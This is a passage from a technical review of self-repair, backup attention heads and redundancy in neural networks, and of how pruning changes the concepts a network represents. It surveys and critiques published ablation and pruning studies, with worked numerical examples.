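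A ratio above 1 doesn't prove there is a backup, though, especially when the measure is accuracy. Suppose the correct class leads by 5 points, and six heads each add 1 point to its score. Removing any one head leaves a lead of 4, so the answer stays right. Removing all six puts the class 1 point behind. Accuracy drops only when all six are removed, even though no head took over another's work. Measuring the lead shows this, because it falls by 1 point when any one head is removed and by 6 when all of them are.

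Something similar happens in vision-language models. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how they respond when an image conflicts with their prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed many answers, and for 85.5% of those, no single-head ablation was enough to change the answer. The paper treats this as redundancy, but it also reports that single ablations reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so most of the result could come from many partial contributions adding up. In PaliGemma 3B, only 35.3% of the changed answers required ablating more than one head, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

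Joint ablation also can't show whether B was already performing A's function or began only after A was removed. Showing this requires comparing B's output before and after the removal. To test whether a change in B's output matters, one can remove A again while freezing B's output at its value in the intact network. If this causes more damage than removing A alone, B's response had been offsetting part of the damage.

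### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The first known case of self-repair comes from GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". They found three "name-mover" heads that copy the right name, "Mary", to the output, and eight "backup name-movers" that contribute more when the three main heads are removed.

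Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this takeover in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used the lead of "Mary" over "John" in logits, the raw scores a model gives possible answers before converting them to probabilities. Removing the three name-movers reduced the lead only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name-movers and the backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of the separate removals.

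Freezing the backups after removing the name-movers reduced the lead by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the backups' response helped preserve the lead. This reduction is smaller than the 1.11 by which the backups' contribution had risen, possibly because other components adjusted when the backups were frozen.

In the intact model, the backups as a group already made about a third of the contribution they made after the removal, so they fall between the two kinds of backup. An analysis of the intact model could have found some of this activity but would have underestimated what the backups can do.

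### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour between whole attention sublayers in Chinchilla 7B, another language model. They gave the model prompts that require factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each sublayer, they compared two measures of importance. The direct effect is what the sublayer's own output adds to the logit of the likeliest next word. The ablation effect is how far that logit falls when the sublayer's output is replaced.

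For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues replaced one attention sublayer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn, and recalculated every layer's direct effect each time.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" gives an example in which ablating the attention sublayer of layer 18 caused the attention sublayer of layer 20 to contribute more. The remaining attention sublayers hardly changed. The paper names this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. The model was trained without any form of dropout, so practice at working with missing parts can't explain the effect.

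The later MLPs also responded, but differently. Several normally lower the score of the most likely word, and they lowered it less after the ablation. This reduces the damage but does not replace anything the missing sublayer did.

Even layer 20's response may only partly replace layer 18. McGrath and colleagues point out that it could restore layer 18's effect on the output without restoring the information that later layers would have taken from it. They suggest ablating several components together to test whether that information is also restored. This matters for pruning because a network that loses several layers depends on the information passed between those that remain.

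### Copy suppression

Weaker opposition also explains part of the repair in GPT-2 small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a head in layer 10 that lowers the score of words the model is about to copy from earlier in the text. For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier components may predict "love" again. The head finds the previous "love" and lowers the score of "love" as the next word, which makes "war" more likely. The paper attributes 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary text to this mechanism.

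In the task with Mary and John, the name-movers copy a name, and the negative heads partly cancel their effect. Suppose the name-movers add 3 points to Mary's lead and the negative heads subtract half of whatever the name-movers add, so the lead is 1.5. Without the name-movers, the negative heads have nothing to suppress, and the lead falls to 0. The lead therefore drops by 1.5 instead of 3, even though no other component supplies the name "Mary".

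This example also shows that joint ablation can make heads look like backups when they are not. Removing the negative heads alone raises the lead by 1.5, and removing both groups lowers it by 1.5. The separate effects cancel out, so the joint loss is greater than their sum. But once the name-movers are gone, removing the negative heads doesn't lower the lead any further, whereas removing a true backup would lower it a lot.

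McDougall and colleagues calculated each later head's share of the repair. If x_c is head c's contribution to the lead before the name-movers' removal and y_c its contribution afterwards, the share is

(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all the later components in the comparison. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total. Backup heads, which respond by imitating the missing heads, use a different mechanism. So even in the best-known example of backups, about two-fifths of the compensation by later heads was a loss of opposition.

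### How complete is the repair?

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary training text instead of a single task. They removed individual heads from several language models and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit of the correct next word, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.5. The self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, or 75% of the head's direct effect.

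Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the words where they mattered most, but it was usually incomplete. The amount also varied greatly from word to word, from almost none to more than the head's original direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head. An average of 75% would therefore be a poor prediction of self-repair on any particular input.

Some heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B were also repaired, which is surprising because no attention or MLP sublayer acts after them in this model. The explanation is layer normalisation. Before calculating its logits, the model divides the final stream by a factor S that is proportional to the length of the stream vector. Ablating a head often shortens this vector, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything that remains in the stream counts for more. If nothing else changes,

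change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

With an original logit of 20, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio of 1.02, the logit changes by 0.4 − 0.51 = −0.11. Normalisation has offset nearly 80% of the loss, although no remaining component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair.

The choice of ablation also affects the normalisation. For one head in Pythia-160M, tested on the 2% of words where its direct effect was greatest, the ratio was above 1 for 91% of the words when the head's output was replaced with its output from another text, 99% when it was replaced with an average output, and 100% when it was replaced with zeros.

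Vision transformers also use layer normalisation, but it is unlikely to explain why a pruned classifier keeps its accuracy. Dividing the final residual stream by a smaller number scales every class score by nearly the same factor, which hardly changes the order of the classes. This can restore the model's confidence in an answer without correcting a wrong answer.

Rushing and Nanda also found that small sets of MLP neurons caused some of the repair. In the intact model, these neurons partly erase an earlier head's output, and they erase less when the head is missing. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt, which may be one reason self-repair is so erratic.

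### Dormant backups or standing opposition?

Two studies from 2026 draw different conclusions from this kind of evidence. Gong and colleagues argue that researchers miss backups because they study components in the intact model. Their method, conditional co-ablation, compares the effect of removing a component u before and after the removal of a known set of components S:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_{S and u}) − E(z_0 − z_u)

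Here z_0 is the intact model's list of logits, and the other subscripts name the components removed. E is the average squared size of a change, weighted by how much that change matters to the model's predicted probabilities. Ignoring this weighting, in the example with A and B, removing B has an effect of 0.1² = 0.01 in the intact network and 1.9² = 3.61 after A is removed, so B's score is 3.61 − 0.01 = 3.60. A component would score about zero if it were irrelevant, or if it were equally important whether or not A is present.

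Researchers tested the method on the 141 heads of GPT-2 small that aren't name-movers. It ranked the eight documented backups above the other heads with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone scored only 0.60. The result also depends on which heads are removed. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40.

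An AUC of 0.94 is less impressive when there are only eight backups to find, because a few false positives ranked near the top barely lower it. Average precision, which is more sensitive to such errors, was 0.56. The list of documented backups also comes from an experiment that removed the same name-movers, so it is not a fully independent test of the method. Still, freezing the eight highest-scoring heads lowered the lead by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight documented backups, so the highest-scoring heads contributed more to the repair.

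The evidence beyond this task is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests involving other groups of heads or different prompts, the method's ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair, but the average rank correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. The method also needs a known set of components to remove. The formula isn't specific to text, so a researcher could use it to look for backups of a particular layer in a ViT.

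In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue instead that self-repair is opposition already present in the intact model. They asked four language models whether factual statements were true, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They set these core neurons to a range of values and measured how the contributions of later components changed.

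They express each value as a dose. If a core neuron's activation is a for one statement and a′ for its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then the dose for a value v is

λ(v) = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. If the neuron's activations are 6 and 2, setting it to zero gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. With activations of 4.5 and 3.5, the same ablation gives a dose of −8. They therefore object that standard ablations apply a different, uncontrolled dose to each input, and that some of these doses lie well outside the natural range.

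Within the natural range, from −1 to 1, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Of 81 later components (mostly single neurons or similar directions in the weights), 68 had a slope γ_r that differed reliably from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights; the other 16 had positive slopes. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the response to two others with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A component that stayed inactive until the signal fell below some level would have produced a bend rather than a straight line. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach showed the same linear response, and all seven were counterweights.

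Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is a constant coupling between components, not a reaction to damage. Their evidence for this is good on their true-or-false task. But they selected components that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of components that counteract others may not be typical. A task with a one-word answer may also involve simpler couplings than recognizing an image.

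The two accounts disagree much more about whether backups are dormant than about whether they exist. The group of backup heads in GPT-2 small has an own_r of 1.68 and a γ_r of −1.11, so it contributes 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 at a dose of 0, although Gong and colleagues measured direct contributions and Ahmad and colleagues measured total effects. A component with these values is a counterweight, because its contribution rises as the main signal falls, and also a functional backup, because it supports the right answer when the signal is gone.

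With the same slope and an own_r of 0, the contribution would rise from −1.11 to 0. This rise after the ablation would look like repair, but the component would contribute nothing in place of the lost signal. Gong and colleagues' score would be negative here, since removing the component has less effect after the loss than before. The value of own_r therefore matters more than the slope when deciding whether a component is a backup. A component with a straight-line response may or may not be a backup, and a response proportional to the loss doesn't rule it out.

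The studies disagree more clearly about layer normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to it, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But Ahmad and colleagues mostly replaced the core neurons' values with those for the opposite answer instead of removing a head's contribution. This needn't shorten the residual stream vector, so both estimates could be right for their own experiments.

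### The joint-ablation ratios in Geneformer

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) makes a much broader claim about redundancy in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov trained SAEs on the model's residual stream and selected eight groups of three related features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11. He switched off the features in each group separately, in pairs and all together, and measured the effects on features in layer 17.

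The ratio for three features is

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

where each d is a standardised effect, the change in a feature's average activation divided by a measure of spread. A companion study had found a ratio of 0.74 for pairs. The new ratio for triples was 0.59, and Kendiukhov interprets the decrease as redundancy that deepens as more features are removed.

But the joint effect is the numerator, so features that back each other up would give a ratio above 1. Only 7 of the 5,000 cases had a ratio above 1, and 94% were clearly below 1. Removing the third feature after the other two also had little further effect, whereas removing the last backup should have a large effect. The results are evidence against backups among these features.

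They could still indicate redundancy in a weaker sense, if the features have overlapping effects on layer 17. But a chain in which each feature depends on the one before it would look the same. If the layer 0 feature feeds the layer 5 feature, which feeds the layer 11 feature, switching off the first disables the other two. Every feature in the chain is then necessary. This is a realistic possibility because the features in each group are related and come from successive depths.

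The formula can also push the ratio below 1. It adds the absolute values of the individual effects, so two independent features with effects of +0.6 and −0.4 have a joint effect of 0.2 and a ratio of 0.2. The standardisation may matter even more. If effects are standardised by the spread of the changes, two independent and equally strong effects would double the average change but multiply the spread by √2. The ratio would then be 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples, very close to the reported values, even without any overlap. This objection is much weaker if effects are standardised by the spread of the feature's normal activations.

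### Evidence from vision networks

The most relevant experiment on CLIP's image encoder is in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024). The paper states that many neurons encode the same concept and compensate for one another's loss. To illustrate this, the researchers ablated all the MLP neurons in layer 9 of a 12-layer model in two ways and measured ImageNet accuracy.

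In one version, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of the neurons in layer 9's MLP with averages and let the later layers process the altered stream. Accuracy was 52.3%. In the other, they replaced only the contribution that goes from these neurons through a later attention head and then directly to the output, and left the rest of the network's computation unchanged. Accuracy was 29.6%. They attribute the difference to self-repair, since the later layers could adjust only in the first version. Any repair must have come from outside layer 9's MLP, because they replaced all of its neurons together.

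However, the first version also cuts longer paths, such as those through later MLPs. If those paths normally counteract what the attention heads contribute, cutting both would do less damage even if the later layers didn't adjust. Freezing the later layers' outputs during the first version would help distinguish self-repair from this constant counteraction. The experiment also doesn't identify which later components compensate, or for which concepts.

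There is more direct evidence that vision transformers (ViTs) can rebuild information about position. Some ViTs use rotary encodings, which rotate vectors inside each attention sublayer according to the positions of image patches. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) describes switching off these rotations in the first six layers and measuring how well position information recovers in later layers. Also switching them off in one head of the later layers reduced the recovery of row information by 3.8 percentage points in one ViT-Base, but reduced the recovery of column information by only 0.3. In a DINOv3 model, the largest such loss was 5.2 points, for column information.

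These later heads evidently help to restore what the early layers did not provide. But rotary encodings supply position information anew at every attention sublayer, and nothing similar supplies information about a concept such as stripes. If layer 3 normally detects stripes, a later layer can recompute them only if enough information about the image's texture is still in the stream.

Removing a group of sublayers can also do far more damage than removing each one separately would suggest. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention sublayers with Mamba sublayers, which process the tokens in sequence. Replacing one sublayer's output with its average lowered accuracy by 0.11 to 0.34 percentage points on average, depending on the model's size, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 points in two attention-only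 transformers. But removing all the sublayers of one type lowered accuracy by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the separate losses. For example, if removing each of six sublayers alone lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, removing all six would lower it by 6.7 to 15.1 points instead of 1.8.

Some of this extra damage could come from disturbing the stream in several places. To check, Kousar and Zia added disturbances of the same size at the same places, but shuffled their channels so that they no longer matched what the sublayers compute. For groups, these controls produced much less extra damage, even when they preserved the alignment between the disturbances. For adjacent pairs, controls that preserved the alignment reproduced most of the extra damage. Without such a control, a high joint-ablation ratio for two neighbouring sublayers is therefore weak evidence that one backs up the other.

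The group result suggests that sublayers of the same type compensate for one another across depth, which is how Kousar and Zia interpret it. But many small contributions to the correct class could affect accuracy in the same way, as in the example with six heads, and shuffled disturbances might not remove those contributions. Group ablation also can't show whether any surviving sublayer changed its output. The double deletions in the VGGT models did little extra damage, so any such compensation probably depends on the network and on which parts are removed.

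## What happens to a network's concepts when it is pruned?

If duplicated concepts protect a network, pruning should remove concepts that have no copies before those that do. Researchers have measured how many recognisable concepts remain in pruned networks, which kinds disappear, and whether the same units still represent those that remain. They don't seem to have tested whether the number of copies a concept has before pruning predicts its survival.

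Even that check would need careful interpretation, because a concept with more units is more likely to keep at least one by chance. If pruning removes half of the units at random, a concept with one unit survives with probability 0.5, while a concept with four units keeps at least one with probability 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.94. These probabilities are the same whether or not the remaining unit can replace the ones removed.

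### Counting concepts in a pruned ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau (2019), in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, counted the concepts in a ResNet-50 as they pruned its weights. They applied Network Dissection to 2,048 units in the last group of layers, where they expected to find mainly objects and scenes. They called a unit interpretable if the pixels where it was most active overlapped with the pixels showing some concept by more than 5% of their combined area. For example, if a unit is most active on 100 pixels, dogs cover 1,000 pixels, and 60 pixels are in both regions, the overlap is 60/1,040 = 5.8%. The unit then counts as a dog unit, although it covers only 6% of the dog pixels.

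Each round of pruning removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. Ten rounds leave about 10.7% of the weights (0.8¹⁰).

| Weights left | Accuracy | Interpretable units and distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 16.8% or more | Same as the original | About as many as before pruning |
| 10% | About 1 point lower | Starting to decline |
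| Less than 10% | Falling faster | Declining further |

Three networks with different random starts all showed this pattern. In the one network that Frankle and Bau analysed by category, scenes and objects were less stable than simpler concepts and more likely to disappear under extreme pruning.

This order of loss partly fits the duplication hypothesis. In the ViTs that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled, early concepts such as colours tended to have more neurons each than late ones. But scenes and objects are also more complex than colours, so they may need more of the weights that pruning removes. Separating these explanations would require comparing equally complex objects that differ in how many units they have.

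Frankle and Bau also checked whether concepts stayed in the same units. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable. About 70% of those recognised the same concept as before, so only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. The total number of interpretable units had barely started to fall, so other units had probably become interpretable. A concept can therefore survive in the network even though the unit that first recognised it has changed.

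We can learn little about spare copies of concepts from these results, mainly because the network was retrained. Frankle and Bau reset the weights to their values from near the start of training, which erased most of what the network had learned, including any copies, and the network then learned its concepts again. This is good evidence that a sixth of the weights is enough to learn about as many concepts, but it doesn't show that spare copies preserved the original ones.

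The units' consistency doesn't solve this problem, because a unit that starts from the same early weights may learn the same concept again. Retraining the unpruned network from those weights would show how much consistency to expect without pruning. Frankle and Bau acknowledge that their procedure gives the network more freedom to learn new representations than ordinary fine-tuning does, and that removing whole filters might produce different results.

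### Concepts for one class at rising sparsity

Other studies of CNNs, cited in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025), have had mixed results. One found no significant relationship between pruning rate and interpretability in GoogLeNet. Another found that the pixels most relevant to a CNN's decisions shifted from objects to the background as pruning increased.

Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, saw a similar shift towards the background in a ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes. They pruned up to 70% of its weights, resetting the remaining weights to their initial values and retraining after each round. They then looked for concepts with a method called CRAFT:

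1. CRAFT takes images that the network assigns to one class, cuts them into crops and records the network's activations for each crop.
2. It approximates the table of activations A as a product UW with no negative entries. Each row of W is a concept, and U lists how strongly each crop shows each concept. Suwal and colleagues asked for ten concepts every time.
3. It varies the strength of each concept and calculates how much of the resulting variation in the network's output is due to that concept. This is the concept's importance.

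The table gives the network's accuracy on all ten classes and the leading concepts for the "parachute" class.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Importance of top concept | Content of leading concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.2% | 0.495 | Bright canopies against a clear sky |
| 10% | 83.1% | 0.449 | Small parachutes in the sky, striped canopies |
| 20% | 84.3% | 0.374 | Close-ups of canopies, patches of blue sky |
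| 30% | 85.6% | 0.358 | Mixed canopies, water and shoreline |
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.320 | Mixed parachute views, sky with partial parachutes |
| 70% | 84.0% | 0.363 | Lines, stripes and canopies together, then mostly unrelated textures and text |

Suwal and colleagues conclude that the network largely keeps its concepts up to 20% pruning, mixes them with unrelated patterns from 30%, and has few coherent ones left at 70%. But they judged this by looking at example crops for a single class. The importance values measure how much a concept affects the output, not how coherent it is. CRAFT also started afresh at each pruning level, so the top concept at 10% may not be the same concept as the top one at 20%. If a pruned network needed 14 concepts to describe its parachute images, the limit of ten would force some of them to merge.

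The quantitative evidence concerns accuracy and saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a decision. Pruning generally made the maps more concentrated, though the gains levelled off after 10–20%. Suwal and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels mattered by removing them and measuring the drop in accuracy. For one of their two kinds of map, the results were best at 50–70% pruning, where the parachute concepts looked worst. Saliency maps can therefore improve while a network's concepts appear to deteriorate.

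The apparent loss of coherence from 30% conflicts with Frankle and Bau's finding that the number of concepts held steady until less than 16.8% of the weights remained. The two studies used different networks, datasets and measures. Frankle and Bau looked for units that met a low threshold for a labelled concept, and a unit could pass that threshold while also responding to unrelated things. Neither study identified which concepts had copies before pruning.

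Accuracy hardly changed, even though the parachute concepts may have lost their coherence. If they did, the network may have learned to classify the images with less distinct concepts, in which case the survival of its original concepts can't explain its accuracy.

### Pruning without retraining in language models

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, avoid the problem of retraining but test only language models. They removed up to 60% of the weights from three models with one or two billion parameters each, then trained separate SAEs on a middle layer of the original and pruned versions. An original model's feature counted as surviving if it and a feature in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

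When Borobia and colleagues removed the smallest 30% of the weights from Gemma 3 1B, rare features survived more often than frequent ones. The survival rate was 76.0% for the rarest fifth of features and 14.6% for the most frequent fifth. The researchers suggest that frequent features encode general information that depends on heavily shared weights, while rare features depend on more specialised weights. This would be some evidence against the duplication hypothesis if frequent features have more copies, but the study didn't count copies.

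The comparison is also seriously flawed, because SAEs trained on the same model from different random starts matched on fewer than 4% of their features, while SAEs for an original and a lightly pruned model matched on 50–80%. Pruning a model shouldn't make its SAE more similar to the original's than leaving the model alone would. A more likely explanation for the higher match is that the SAEs for the original and pruned models shared a random start, since Borobia and colleagues used the same seed as the reference for comparisons across pruning levels. Training changes a feature's direction mainly when the feature is active, so rare features may have stayed closer to their shared starting point.

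Feature survival was also a poor guide to function. When 30% of Gemma 3 1B's weights were removed, simply removing the smallest weights preserved 52% of features, while the Wanda method, which also considers the size of each weight's inputs, preserved 67%. But Wanda harmed the model more, raising its perplexity from 64 to 822, compared with 333 when the smallest weights were removed. Borobia and colleagues also switched off individual features and found that those most likely to survive pruning affected the output no more than those least likely to.

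### Choosing what to prune by concept

One could test whether duplicates make a network easier to prune by comparing the effect of removing them with the effect of removing units from the same layers that have similar activity and weights but no close match elsewhere. If removing the duplicates did less damage before any retraining, the copies would be helping the network tolerate pruning. Several pruning methods use concepts to choose what to remove, but their published tests don't include this comparison.

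Some methods exclude duplicate concepts from the start. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) traces pathways between concepts in neighbouring layers of small CNNs, but leaves out any pathway with the same concept at both ends. The remaining pathways can show how "cornered shape" leads to "digit 7", but not whether two layers both represent "cornered shape".

Danek and Ramaswamy, in *Concept-Aware Pruning via Disentangled Subspaces for Robust Convolutional Networks*, point out that duplication can make pruning worse. A network may have several copies of one decision strategy, such as relying on the colour green, and pruning may keep them all while removing different strategies. They cite earlier work by Kaixuan Yao and colleagues for this and don't measure it themselves.

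Suppose two filters for green each have an importance score of 10 and a filter for leaf shape has a score of 8. A method that keeps the two highest-scoring filters would keep both green ones and remove the one for leaf shape. Scoring filters by the damage from removing each one alone can cause the opposite problem. If either green filter can fully replace the other, each will score about zero, and a method that ranks the filters only once may remove both.

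Danek and Ramaswamy's own method, Concept-aware Network Pruning (CNP), removes concepts that a person has judged to be misleading. It divides one layer's activations in a VGG-16 into four groups of 128 directions, each meant to represent one concept. If a is the activation vector and U_k contains the directions for concept k, then

a = Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ a

Dropping one term from the sum removes that concept. CNP then estimates how much each filter still contributes to the output and removes those that contribute least. It removes 5% of the total at a time and fine-tunes the network for two epochs after each step.

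In one test, the network had to distinguish cartons from dugongs, and many of the carton photographs had watermarks. Danek and Ramaswamy used CNP to remove the watermark concept and prune up to 80% of the filters. The network was then more accurate than one pruned the same way without removing the concept, particularly on watermarked dugong photographs. When they repeated the test with crates and packets, CNP did not significantly improve accuracy on the corresponding images. *Concept-Aware Pruning for Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on CNP, also reports better results than ordinary pruning for under-represented subgroups.

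CNP removes concepts because they are misleading, regardless of whether the network has copies of them. Danek and Ramaswamy compared it only with ordinary pruning, so its advantage could come entirely from removing a harmful concept. Their results also illustrate how retraining can hide a loss. Danek and Ramaswamy suggest that a network that relies heavily on watermarks may relearn them in other directions during fine-tuning. Performance collapsed without fine-tuning between steps, so any copies in the network were not enough to preserve its accuracy.

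Formica, Bombarda and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Resource-constrained Software Systems with DNN Components*, use concepts to decide which neurons to keep. They tested this on the two large fully connected layers of a VGG-19, each with 4,096 neurons. For every concept, a decision tree learns rules for recognising it from the neurons' activations, such as "neuron 12 is below 1.65 and neuron 543 is below 3.21". The method removes the neurons that don't appear in any reliable rule, then repeats the process on the smaller network.

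The first round removed 39% of the neurons and lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 81.7%. After 70 rounds, 83% of the neurons were gone, the model's file was 72% smaller, and accuracy was 75.2%.

This method probably does remove many duplicates. Once a tree has used one of two identical neurons, the other adds no information, so it is unlikely to appear in a rule. But the method also removes neurons that are irrelevant to the task. There may be many of these, because VGG-19 learned to distinguish 1,000 classes and the test used only ten broad categories made from 20 of them. Formica and colleagues don't separate the duplicates from the irrelevant neurons, and they don't compare their method with removing neurons at random or by weight size.

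Their comparison of different settings shows that the neurons weren't interchangeable. In one version, they let the trees learn from images that the network had misclassified. After one round, this version had 1,804 neurons left and 70.8% accuracy. The standard version still had 76.8% accuracy with slightly fewer neurons, 1,726. If most neurons had equally good substitutes, the choice of which to keep would have mattered less.

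### Concepts and heads in a video transformer

In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) used concepts to choose which attention heads to remove from VideoMAE, a transformer that classifies actions in short videos. They used the features inside each head to divide each video into regions that extend over space and time, then grouped similar regions from different videos into concepts.

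Hiding a single concept had little effect on the model, so they hid many at once, at random, across all the layers and heads. The importance of concept i is

s_i = (1/K) Σ (intact performance − performance with mask k)

where K is the number of random masks, and the sum covers only the masks that hide concept i. They used 4,000 masks for VideoMAE.

The small effect of hiding one concept could mean that other concepts back it up or that many concepts each contribute a little, and average importance can't distinguish these cases. The same masks could also be used to measure the effect of hiding similar concepts together. If each mask hid half of the concepts, about 1,000 of the 4,000 masks would hide any particular pair. Kowal and colleagues calculated only the importance of individual concepts and heads.

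They then removed the least important heads for six classes of action that involve spilling.

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Billions of operations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 180.5 |
| 33% | 41.4% | 121.5 |
| 50% | 37.8% | 91.1 |

The gain at 33% suggests that some of the removed heads were interfering with these classes, which would make them harmful rather than redundant, like the CLIP heads whose removal improved retrieval. Other removed heads may have been useful only for actions outside the six classes. The ranking measures each head's importance, not whether another head holds the same concept, so the experiment doesn't compare duplicates with matched non-duplicates.

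### Removing similar neurons and retraining

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* comes closest to removing duplicates specifically. Its networks are far simpler than an image classifier. Each is a small MLP that learns to draw one picture, such as a skull, by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. The researchers repeatedly removed neurons that resembled others in the same layer and retrained the rest, which reduced the skull network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining neurons had clearer patterns, many of them symmetrical like the skull.

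The test for this change alters one weight at a time and uses a vision-language model to compare the new picture with the original. The compositional score is the share of weights that pass. Networks pruned by similarity scored above zero on all three main pictures, while networks of the same size pruned by three other methods scored zero. The number of weights alone therefore doesn't explain the difference.

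What the score measures is less clear. According to the main text, a weight passes if the picture still shows the same object, but under the published prompt, the vision-language model answers whether the picture has meaningfully changed. A "yes" would have opposite meanings in the two versions.

The removed neurons may not all have been duplicates. The method treats two neurons as redundant if the cosine similarity of their responses exceeds 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer. With 20 active neurons, the threshold is only 0.05, so two neurons could count as redundant even if their responses were almost at right angles. A control that removed the same number of less similar neurons from each layer would help show whether similarity was the important factor. The three other pruning methods don't provide this control, because they use different criteria for what to remove.

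The study also found that the features of networks pruned by similarity were closer to being at right angles to one another. If the columns of F are the features, scaled to length 1, the measure of error is

‖FᵀF − I‖

which is zero when all the features are at right angles. Some improvement is almost guaranteed, since the method removes similar neurons. Having fewer neurons can also lower the error by itself. If every pair of features has a cosine similarity of 0.1, the error is about 1.95 for 20 features but only 0.45 for five, unless the researchers adjusted for the number of features.

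The clearer structure also depended on the setup. For the skull, it appeared in a network with 12 layers but not in one with 11 or 13, and it did not appear when one network had to learn three pictures. A classifier has to recognise many kinds of object with the same layers, so removing similar neurons from a classifier may not have the same effect.

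## What else could explain tolerance of pruning?

There are alternatives to duplication across layers besides tiny updates and concepts that the task never uses. A layer may have taken one small step among many similar ones, or the duplicates may all be within a single layer, which would protect the network if it lost some of that layer's units but not if it lost the whole layer. Each alternative makes at least one prediction that duplication across layers doesn't, but most published experiments weren't designed to compare these explanations.

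### Small updates

If a deleted layer's update g(h) was tiny, the next layer receives almost the same input as before, so deleting the layer may do little harm even if no other layer computes the same thing.

*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) measured the length of each layer's update relative to its input, ‖g(h)‖ / ‖h‖, in four residual CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. In two of the networks, the first few layers made large updates, up to twice as long as their input, and later layers made much shorter ones. The researchers then deleted one layer at a time without retraining. In these two networks, deleting one of the first few layers was catastrophic, while deleting most of the later ones had minimal effect. The other two networks had less extreme updates, and no single deletion was as damaging.

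This match between update size and damage is good evidence that size matters. It doesn't rule out copies as an explanation, because the study didn't examine which concepts the layers held. Size alone also doesn't reliably predict damage, since Gemma-3-12B had small but essential updates.

Jastrzębski and colleagues also derive an approximation that takes direction into account. Let L(h_i) be the loss, a measure of error, if the classifier worked directly from the stream entering layer i. For short updates, the final loss is roughly

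L(h_i) + Σ_j g_j · ∂L/∂h_j

where the sum covers layer i and all later layers. The gradient ∂L/∂h_j is the direction in which a change to the stream raises the loss fastest. Suppose the stream is about 100 units long and the gradient is (−1, 0). An update of (0.1, 3) lowers the loss by 0.1, and an update of (0.5, 0) lowers it by 0.5. The first layer is therefore more expendable, although its update is six times as long.

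Because these contributions add up, removing two layers should do about as much damage as the two separate removals combined. This fits the results of deleting two layers from the VGGT models better than duplication does. If a layer makes a large, influential update but its concepts also exist elsewhere, duplication predicts that the network could do without it, whereas the small-update explanation predicts that removing it would do serious damage.

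### Many short paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explain the tolerance by the number of routes through a residual network. After two layers, the stream is

h_0 + g_1(h_0) + g_2(h_0 + g_1(h_0))

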